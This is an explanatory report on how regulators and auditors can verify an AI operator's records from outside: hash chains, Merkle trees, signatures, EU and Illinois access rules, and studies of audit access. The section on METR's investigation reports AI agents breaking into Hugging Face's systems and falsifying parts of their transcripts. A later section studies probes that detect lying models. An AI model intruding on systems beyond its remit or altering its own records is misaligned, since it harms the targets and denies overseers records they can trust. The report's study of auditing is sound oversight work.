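# Verifying AI System Records from Outside the Operator's Infrastructure

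## Checking an operator's AI records from outside: the basic ideas

Companies that run AI systems keep records of what those systems do, such as which loan applicants a credit model refused, which version of a model was live on a given day, and how a model scored on a safety test before release. Regulators, courts, auditors and people affected by a decision turn to these records when something goes wrong. Outside verification methods let them check a record without taking the company's word for it or working on its premises or computers. Some of these methods are decades-old cryptographic techniques, and others come from institutions that older industries use, such as escrow, accreditation and auditing.

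These ideas all respond to one problem: the party with the most reason to alter a record is usually the party that stores it. When a record goes missing, outsiders often cannot tell whether the cause was fraud or disorganisation. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, hit a young couple in Florida and killed one of them. The car immediately uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion. When the survivor and the victim's family sued, Tesla said it did not have the data. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot from the car's computer in 2024, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla's lawyer called the company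 "clumsy". The judge did not find sufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data. The dispute ended only because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's control units, and the police have no such second copy when an AI system runs in a data centre.

### Parties, records and tasks

The operator is the company that develops or runs the AI system and produces its records. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the operator. An auditor examines the operator's records, systems or conduct against some standard and reports the result to others. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish internal auditors, whom the operator employs, from external ones. They note that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and do not regard them as independent. Here, "auditor"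 means an external auditor.

A record is any stored account of what an AI system did or of how people built or tested it. Records include decision logs, transcripts, test results, model versions and documents written by people. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single chronological ledger that joins a model's technical history to the approvals and waivers people signed, so that a reader can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. For a single action by an AI agent, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guidance calls for: the agent's identity, the human who authorised it, the data it touched and how sensitive they were, the operation, the result of any policy check, and a timestamp. The operator should record all this when the event happens,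 because a record that staff reconstruct at the end of the process is much weaker evidence.

People often use the word "audit" for three different jobs without distinguishing them. Checking a record means finding out whether it is the same record the operator made at the time. Testing a model means running it, or studying its outputs, to learn how it behaves. Judging a company's practices means asking whether its staff follow its rules and whether those rules are good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes third-party audits of the leading AI developers, uses slightly different terms. It uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or the organisation behind it, and an audit can include both.

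Checking an operator's records, testing its model and reviewing its conduct are separate jobs. A lender may keep an intact record of an unlawful refusal, or use a fair model but ignore complaints. Hashes and signatures are useful almost entirely for checking records. They can also support a test of a model, and secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs extend that support to data the auditor never sees. No cryptographic tool can establish that a complaints department reads the complaints it receives. A lender with an opaque credit model can still keep records that an outsider can check. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation, whether or not a system is transparent or explainable.

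### Reasons to stay outside, and reasons to go in

Operators have defensible reasons to limit access. Model weights and training data are valuable trade secrets, and Brundage and colleagues point out that deep access exposes them to leaks, theft and sabotage. Privacy law restricts who may see some datasets. Export controls may bar foreign nationals from certain information, and rival companies that share an auditor worry that their methods will reach competitors.

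Access also costs money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Such an audit lasts from several weeks to a few months and largely takes the company's statements at face value. An audit that relies mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous access might cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are for developers of the most advanced AI, and a lender's costs would differ. Still, an auditor who can check records with a laptop can spend more of the budget on questions that need a person.

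An auditor who keeps working notes on the audited company's computers can also lose them through the company's honest mistake. In the copyright suit that The New York Times and the Daily News brought against OpenAI, the company provided two virtual machines for searching its training data, and the publishers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours on the search. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024) gives the lawyers' account that OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one of the machines on November 14, 2024. The lawyers called the deletion accidental. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the folder structure and file names. Notebookcheck reported that an OpenAI spokesperson disputed the publishers' characterisation of events.

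An auditor may still need access inside the operator's organization. Everything an outsider receives has passed through the operator's hands at least once, so a purely external check has trouble establishing completeness, meaning that every event that should have left a record did leave one. Inside access is the main way to look for what the operator has withheld. For this, Brundage and colleagues suggest measures that include random sampling of logs, comparison of private documents with public ones, protected channels for whistleblowers, and an accounting of computing power that would expose an undisclosed training run. They also expect auditors to read meeting notes, incident reports and internal risk assessments, and to interview staff about whatever nobody wrote down.

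### A lender, an applicant and a regulator

Consider a lender whose AI system makes one million credit decisions a year, or about 2,700 a day. The lender's published rule is to approve anyone who scores 600 or more. On March 3, the system gives an applicant a score of 612 but refuses the loan because of a software fault. The applicant complains to the lender and then to the regulator. On November 3, the regulator asks the lender for the record. By then, someone at the lender has noticed the fault and changed the recorded score from 612 to 588.

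Suppose the lender keeps its decisions in an ordinary database, where staff with the right password can edit any row. The regulator receives a row with the application number, a score of 588, the word "refused" and a creation date of March 3. The regulator can conclude that the database contains this row in November and that the lender is willing to vouch for it. That has some value, because lying to a regulator is risky and a former employee may expose the lie. But the row does not show that the score was 588 in March. Staff can edit the creation date too, and the regulator cannot tell whether the lender deleted other rows. The lender's backups might answer both questions, but the lender holds those as well. The best independent evidence may be the applicant's copy of the refusal letter, if it mentions the score.

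Better internal controls only partly protect records from tampering. NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, calls for separation of duties and for protection of audit information against unauthorised modification and deletion. A lender that follows it will stop a rogue clerk from altering records, but its own management can still authorise the change.

The database's purpose also matters. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes logs, which programmers write to help other programmers debug, from evidence, which a system produces for someone reconstructing a decision long afterwards. Logs vary with the habits of whoever wrote the code, whereas evidence has a fixed set of fields. Staff correct evidence by adding a later entry that refers to the original, never by overwriting it. Under that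 practice, the lender's database would contain both 612 and 588, and the regulator would ask about the difference.

### Hashes, chains, trees, signatures and timestamps

A few cryptographic tools that predate modern AI can reveal the lender's edit. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI policy decisions, treats Merkle trees and signed logs as established techniques.

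A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An outsider can't work backwards from a hash to the file, but if a record has only a few possible contents, they can hash each of them and look for a match. A careful operator therefore adds a long random number to every record before hashing it.

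A hash chain links records in order. The program hashes the first record, joins the result to the second record and hashes the pair, and so on through the remaining records. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) writes each link as ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ), where H is the hash function, eⱼ is the evidence for event j and ‖ means "joined to". The table follows four of the lender's decisions through such a chain, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

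| Decision | Link computed on March 3 | Link after the edit of 612 to 588 |
|---|---|---|
| 4070, approved, 702 | 5d1f | 5d1f |
| 4071, refused, 612 | a83c | 19e7 |
| 4072, approved, 655 | 07b2 | c460 |
| 4073, refused, 571 | e94a | 3b08 |

The edit changes the link for decision 4071 and every link after it, so anyone who remembers the last link, e94a, can tell that something earlier has changed. Kao proves that, in general, anyone who produced two different sequences with the same final link would have found two inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do. One short value therefore fixes the content and order of the whole sequence, however long it is.

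Chains take little computing time to run. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) built one for AI-assisted work and checked 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds on a single processor core. The time grows in proportion to the number of events, so the lender's whole year would take about 12 seconds. Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events in 2,000 randomised trials, and the check caught every change. This confirms that the software works as designed, but the trials did not include rebuilding the rest of the chain after a change. Because the lender controls the storage, it can change 612 to 588, recompute every later link in under a minute at the speeds Nakrani measured, and give the regulator a chain that passes. Nakrani acknowledges this gap and leaves the remedy, keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere outside, to future work.

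A Merkle tree lets the regulator check one decision without seeing any other applicant's data. With a chain, checking a decision against the final hash requires every decision after it, including other people's. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs instead. For the four decisions above, the program hashes each record to get h₁ to h₄, then hashes h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, and then hashes the two results together to get the root. To show that decision 4071 belongs to the set, the lender hands over the record, along with h₁ and the combined hash of h₃ and h₄. The regulator recomputes the root from these and compares it with the original. With four records the proof needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the set adds one more. A million records need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

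A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The lender's software creates signatures with a signing key and publishes a matching verification key, which can only check them. In Kao's scheme, the operator hashes each field of an event, combines the hashes and signs the result. The checker recomputes the hashes and tests the signature. Kao proves that a forger without the signing key cannot pass off an event the operator never signed. This does not protect against the lender, which has the key and can sign an altered record. A signature binds the lender once somebody else holds a copy. If the applicant had received a signed record with the score of 612 in March, the lender could not deny signing it in November, and two signed records with different scores would prove that one of them was false.

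A trusted timestamp supplies the date. The lender sends a hash to an independent service, which adds the time from its own clock, signs both and returns the result. The service never sees the record. If the lender does this every night with the root of the day's Merkle tree, that root becomes a commitment, a hash handed over at a known time so that nobody can later change the records behind it without being noticed. In November the regulator recomputes the root from the record with 588. The result does not match the root stamped on the night of March 3, which exposes the edit.

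The timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain moment. If somebody at the lender had changed the score on the afternoon of March 3, before the nightly stamp, the false record would pass every later check. Stamping every minute would shrink that window, but it would not help if the software recorded the wrong score.

### Where the evidence can go, and whom to trust

Each of these tools works as a check on the operator only if a hash, a signed copy, a key, or a person is outside the operator's control. There are three main ways to arrange this, and each requires the regulator to trust a different party.

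With deposited evidence, the operator sends commitments or encrypted records to an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds them and releases them under agreed conditions. The regulator must trust the agent to keep what it received, to date it honestly and not to collude with the operator. If the agent holds only hashes, it can expose an altered record but cannot replace a lost one. In the Tesla case, a deposited hash would have shown that a snapshot existed, but the plaintiffs would still have needed the file.

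With verification keys, the regulator or auditor can check the lender's signatures without an intermediary, but must trust whoever controls the signing key. If the lender can use that key whenever it likes, a valid signature shows only what the lender is willing to sign today. The key therefore has to be held in hardware or by a party that will not re-sign old decisions on request. The regulator also needs to know that the lender shows everyone the same log. A witness, an independent party that countersigns the state of the log, can provide that assurance. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, the system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, anchors its verification keys outside the system but has no witness.

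Certified evaluators, licensed by a public or private body, examine the operator's records, models and practices from the inside and publish a conclusion that others rely on. Of the three arrangements, only this one can examine the complaints department. It also requires the most trust, because the applicant and the public see the certificate but not the evidence. They have to trust the evaluator's competence and the body that issued the licence. Where the lender chooses and pays the evaluator, they also have to trust that the evaluator is willing to displease a client.

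## What auditors and regulators may see today, and where

Every outside check requires access to something, such as a hash, a log file or an hour with an engineer. Statutes and private contracts determine what an outsider can access. They combine several permissions that an operator can grant or refuse separately, so an auditor may have generous terms on one and poor terms on another.

### The terms of access

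People argue most about what the outsider sees. An operator can give outsiders access to a model's outputs, its internal calculations, its logs, the documents staff wrote, or the staff themselves, and each helps answer different questions. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender's March 3 record is genuine needs the logs, and full access to the credit model would not help.

An auditor's control over her tools and notes also depends on where she works. If she works from her own office, over a remote connection or on files the operator has sent, she uses her own software and keeps her own notes. On the operator's premises, she usually uses the operator's machines and follows its rules. In the copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspapers' lawyers lost their search data because it was stored on a machine the company controlled.

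A two-day visit also gives an auditor only one look at the records. To detect an alteration, somebody has to see the record twice or keep a hash from the first look. Models and their surrounding software also change after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to attach explicit conditions to each finding and let it lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

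Auditors need the right to copy records so that others can recheck their work. Without copies or notes, a finding rests on the auditor's memory, and a second auditor has to start again. Finally, somebody decides which passages of the report other people may read. If the operator decides, it can remove frank passages before the regulator sees them, even when the auditor had full access.

Suppose the lender either lets an auditor read all one million of its decisions for two days in a locked room, without taking notes, or emails her 500 decisions to keep. She sees far more in the room, but if the lender changes a score the following month, she can detect the change only by checking it against the emailed copies.

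### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep logs of what "high-risk" AI systems do. This legal category includes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy. The Act covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the company that uses it the deployer. A lender that uses a credit model it built is both.

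Four articles matter most for records:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events have to help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help companies monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same six-month minimum on the deployer.
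- Article 21 requires the provider to give a national authority access to the logs when the authority makes a reasoned request.

The duties to keep logs and hand them over apply only to logs a company controls. A deployer that rents a system may never hold the detailed logs, and a provider whose customers run the software on their own computers may not hold them either. An authority may therefore have to ask both the deployer and the provider.

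Six months is short for a dispute like the lender's. The lender refused the applicant on March 3, so the minimum period ended on September 3. A lender that kept logs for only that long could have deleted the record two months before the regulator asked on November 3. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires, and that law often sets longer periods. Data protection law may shorten these periods. The Act requires the provider to keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years after putting the system on the market.

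Article 12 also doesn't specify what most logs must contain. It lists minimum contents for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, including the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. It has no such list for credit models, so a lender might argue that its logs need not contain the score. These articles don't require anyone to hash the logs, sign them or deposit anything outside the company, so a lender could comply with a request by handing over an edited log.

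Under Article 74 of the Act, national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on high-risk systems, may have full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, so far as their task requires. Where appropriate, and with security safeguards, they can get this access through a programming interface or other remote tools. They may also use some of their inspection powers under EU product law, such as unannounced inspections, remotely. To obtain source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and that other tests and checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 21 does not specify where or how an authority reads the logs, so the authority and the company are left to settle that.

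Under Article 91, the European Commission can itself demand documentation on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If the documentation is insufficient, or if the Commission suspects serious risks across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can use a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

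The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 of the Act without changing their content. According to the recitals in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the rules on high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they will apply from August 2, 2028, also instead of August 2, 2026. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states being late in setting up their authorities.

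The postponement weakens Article 74 for now, even though that article is in a different chapter. Its main access powers concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. In December 2026, a national authority therefore still cannot use the AI Act to demand a lender's logs. The Commission can demand remote access to a chatbot's underlying model at that time, because the postponement does not affect its powers over general-purpose models.

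The amendments could also narrow the log duties for some products. A new paragraph in Article 2 lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in certain regulated products where product safety law gives equal or better protection. These include the articles on recording events, keeping logs and handing them over. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. The exception does not cover credit scoring.

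### Illinois: the auditor sees more than the state

Illinois took a different approach in the first US law to require outside audits of AI developers, signed in July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires an auditor, who sees the confidential material and writes a report. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, so it would not cover the lender. The annual audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

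The auditor examines whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The required audit does not cover safety incident reporting or whistleblower protections because they are in other sections.

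The Act requires the developer to give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Act's examples include review on the developer's premises, confidentiality requirements, and restrictions on taking notes or on copying, retaining or removing materials.

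These restrictions affect the cryptographic methods because a hash is a kind of note. An auditor who recorded the hash of each document she read could show years later whether the developer had given a court the same document. A developer can prevent this by banning all notes and copies, and the Act makes no exception for hashes.

The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a note for the law firm's clients, predicts that few firms will qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI researchers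 may lack audit experience. Illinois does not license these auditors, though some federal proposals would.

The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and any recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over compliance
- the people who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
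- the method, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The requirement to describe the information reviewed is useful to outside readers. If an auditor worked for three days from summaries the developer had prepared, the report should show that, unless the developer redacts it.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. Law firms disagree about what the state receives. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists publication of a redacted version separately from delivery of "the audit report" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, which suggests that officials receive the full document. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes officials receiving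 a copy on request and does not mention redactions in its account of the audit duty. Latham & Watkins describes a redacted copy, as does DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which adds that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one.

The enacted text supports Latham & Watkins and DLA Piper's reading. Section 10(d)(4) requires the developer to send the agency and the attorney general "a copy of the redacted report". If they ask for access, they get the report "with redactions", under the same rules as the published version. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus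 five years. The Act does not appoint anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary.

Section 15(f) may explain some of the confusion. It exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general. Legislators evidently thought the state might come to hold such a report, perhaps because a developer volunteers it or the attorney general obtains it in a lawsuit. But the clause gives the state no right to demand one.

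An earlier draft would have given officials much more access. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, with a second amendment that the same senator filed eight days later. The enacted law follows the second amendment on every point in the table.

| | Draft of May 11 | Draft of May 19, and the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | January 2027 | January 2028 |
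| Restrictions on the auditor | None listed | On-premises review, limits on notes and copies, confidentiality |
| Auditor's independence | No detailed rules | No financial interest either way, and no pay that depends on results |
| Failures to report | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
| Report available to the state on request | Redacted only as federal law requires | Redacted by the developer |

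The second draft made the auditor more independent but gave the state less information. Under current law, the only outsider sure to see the full findings is a firm the developer chose. Brundage and colleagues suggest instead that in some cases regulators should receive the full report while the public gets a summary or redacted version.

Large developers must send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to officials within 72 hours, giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short statement of what happened. The summaries and reports are the developer's own accounts, and the Act does not require developers to keep logs that could be used to check them.

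Only the attorney general can seek the Act's main civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The agency can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing the required annual disclosure statement or not correcting false information in it. The Act lists failing to have an audit among the violations that the attorney general can pursue. It does not separately list withholding materials from an auditor, although the attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access is not the audit the Act requires. The office would first have to learn that materials were withheld, most likely from an audit report that the developer has redacted.

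### Six days at OpenAI

Until such audits begin, outsiders mostly see AI companies' confidential records by invitation. The best documented recent case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes the terms in unusual detail.

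Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on contract to METR, did the work. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises. The plan had been for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they noted in their drafts that the data had gaps.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already published as suitable for such an investigation, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the company's own investigation was sound. OpenAI also set the range of dates.

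The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and from messages the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But OpenAI's staff had extracted the data. The investigators could request more datasets, and received several, but had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI told them it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

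The first batch contained about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, the investigators finally received 1,196 transcripts, some of them also in the first batch, from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message channel. If the investigation had ended on schedule, it would have relied on a sample chosen by the company under investigation.

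Agents had also falsified parts of some transcripts, so even a complete and unredacted set of records was not wholly reliable.

OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. Before it started or while it negotiated the text, METR secured the right to always describe the scope and terms of the engagement, and to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. METR declared that OpenAI had not, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement takes little effort and is useful because readers who cannot see the redacted passages at least learn how important someone who has seen them thinks they are. The Illinois Act does not require auditors to provide anything similar.

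METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models through the company's API, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. Three people could not read transcripts of that length in six days, so the investigators needed AI to search and summarise them. They therefore depended on OpenAI for the evidence, the premises and the tool they used to read the evidence.

METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It writes that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

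Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe METR's work as the only external investigation of the incident. They add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, which defines reportable incidents narrowly. Under that law, no authority could insist that OpenAI improve its terms, which may look restrictive.

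### Levels of assurance

A brief visit and a thorough examination can both produce a document called an audit, so readers need a way to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level reached in current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI developers. At AAL-2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Auditors assume progressively less at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they can rule out material deception by the company.

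METR's work at OpenAI does not fit neatly on this scale because it examined a single incident rather than the company's practices. The investigators read raw records rather than relying only on the company's word, but they trusted OpenAI's claim that the transcripts it provided were unredacted.

Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The technical difficulty is that the top level promises to rule out deception, which requires evidence the company could not have shaped. Auditors have to know that no logs are missing, that the model they tested is the one customers use, and that the company did not train another model without telling them. At present they learn all of this from the company. Hashes and signatures do not show that records are complete, so auditors would also need independent measurements, for example of how much computing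 power the company uses. Some of the evidence is also too sensitive to share freely. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on site under strict confidentiality, or having an AI system analyse or summarise it for them. METR's investigators, who had to rely on AI analysis, reported frequent errors that were hard to catch.

The organisational difficulty is a shortage of people and routines. Auditing an entire company requires expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Brundage and colleagues expect that a single firm will often lack some of this expertise and need subcontractors or partners. They also want automated monitoring between periodic examinations, which would require companies to keep a channel open to outsiders all year. They recommend a funded research programme and early pilots with the companies closest to the state of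 the art, first at AAL-3 and later at AAL-4.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Auditors keep asking for access to models' internals, and developers resist giving it. Goyal and colleagues used three simulated audits to test whether an auditor who is refused this access could compensate with more queries or a more powerful method of analysis.

In each case, the auditor is a small neural network, called a probe, that receives some information from the model under audit and gives a verdict. The experiments vary three resources: access, data and computing power. Access ranges from the model's final answer alone, to the numerical score behind the answer, to the activity in its internal layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has. Computing power is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. The experiments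 test probes at every combination of the three. If two combinations perform equally well, an auditor can swap one resource for another, and the results show how much of one replaces a given amount of the other.

| Task | What the probe had to find out | Models audited | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate |
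| Manipulation | Whether the developer returned the model's real answer or its answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model |
| Lying | Whether a language model's reply was a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |

In the fairness task, the auditor had to estimate Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the model's prediction for a person and A marks which of two groups the person belongs to. If a lender's model approves 70% of one group and 60% of the other, Δ is 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. The small benefit of internal access is expected, because Δ is a difference between two averages of the model's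 outputs, and those outputs contain everything the auditor needs.

The manipulation task tested whether an auditor could detect a dishonest developer's tampering. For each query, the developer could secretly substitute the model's response to a similar input that produced the opposite answer. In the lender's case, an auditor would submit a test application and receive the decision on someone else's. Goyal and colleagues measured the probability that a probe would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the final answer, the result stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the numerical score behind the answer raised it by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries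 per model brought little further improvement.

Together, these two results make it risky for an auditor to give up access to a model's internals in return for more queries. A lender might offer thousands of extra queries on condition that its model stays closed. Those queries would help more than internals in measuring fairness, but the auditor would lose the only resource that helped to expose substituted answers, and could end up with a very precise estimate based on whatever answers the lender chose to send. Even with full access, the average score was roughly 0.7, well short of reliable detection.

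For detecting lies, access to a first internal layer helped most. It raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer could provide most of the benefit by exposing one layer. More data partly made up for a lack of internal access. Without any layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the score by about 0.17, to 0.90, but an auditor with one layer and only 100 transcripts still scored 0.92. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score reached 0.98. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts. For Mistral, one of the four models, more data could make up for the missing layers, so an access rule based on tests of one model might be wrong for another.

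These high scores are for the kind of lie on which Goyal and colleagues trained the probes, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. The probes did no better than guessing on one kind, in which a model answers differently under pressure than in neutral conditions. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, possibly because they had learned the peculiarities of the training examples. An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie, so the lower scores are a better guide to how well the probes would work in an audit.

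The fairness and manipulation results come from very small classifiers that each took five numbers as input, and Goyal and colleagues generated the data artificially. A real credit model may use hundreds of inputs that depend on one another, and a frontier model is many orders of magnitude larger. Outputs should still be enough to measure a gap in outputs at that scale, because this follows from the definition of the gap. But the definition gives no reason to expect that 100 queries will still be enough, or that the layer nearest the input will still be the revealing one.

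The simulated auditor also had advantages that no real one has. Goyal and colleagues trained it on more than a thousand classifiers whose true fairness gap they already knew, or on answers they had already labelled as honest or manipulated. An auditor who visits a lender has only one model, with no known gap or labelled answers to learn from. The exchange-rate charts show the best of 64 runs at each combination, but a real auditor could not tell which of her attempts was the best. The experiments may also understate what auditors can do, since, as Goyal and colleagues point out, a better method could get more from the same resources.

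The dishonest developer also used a simple method, swapping one genuine response for another and supplying the replacement's own internal activity. Fabricated internal activity would be harder to catch, and Goyal and colleagues expect that catching it would require a more sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples. They varied only access to the model. No one has yet measured how much an auditor gains from logs, internal documents or a longer visit, which take up most of the Illinois Act and most of METR's terms, although the same procedure could in principle test this.

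## What a checked record proves and what it leaves open

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still omit the decision a regulator most needs to see. Hashes, signatures and timestamps each establish something specific, but people easily take "verified" to mean more than that. Five properties therefore need separate definitions.

### Five properties of a record

The table defines each property and gives a way in which the lender's records could have it without having the next one.

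| Property | Meaning | Lender's records that have it but lack the next |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A known party made or signed the record | The lender signs the altered record, with the score of 588, in November |
| Integrity | The record has not changed since an outsider received its hash | The lender hands over a hash in October for a record it dates March 3 |
| Order and time | The record has a fixed place among the others and existed by a known moment | The lender timestamps its log every night but never enters decision 4071 |
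| Completeness | Every event within a stated scope has a record | The lender records all one million decisions, but its software writes wrong scores |
| Truth | The record describes what happened | (last property) |

A record can also be true even if nobody can establish who wrote it or when, as may be the case with an employee's unsigned note.

A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. If the record's hash also covers the previous night's root, which was unpredictable, nobody could have computed the hash before that root existed.

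Completeness depends on a scope, such as "every credit decision between January 1 and December 31". Financial auditors pair it with a property called occurrence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes the pair from ISA 315, an international auditing standard. Completeness means that every event in scope has a matching record, and occurrence means that every record has a matching event in scope. A log with invented entries fails on occurrence, and therefore on truth.

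*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, is intended to make the first four properties checkable but does not address whether decisions were correct. For completeness, it relies partly on two Merkle tree proofs. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that a later version of the log extends an earlier one without removing or changing anything. Together they expose the deletion of a logged record, but neither can expose an event that was never logged.

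### Records that pass the checks and still mislead

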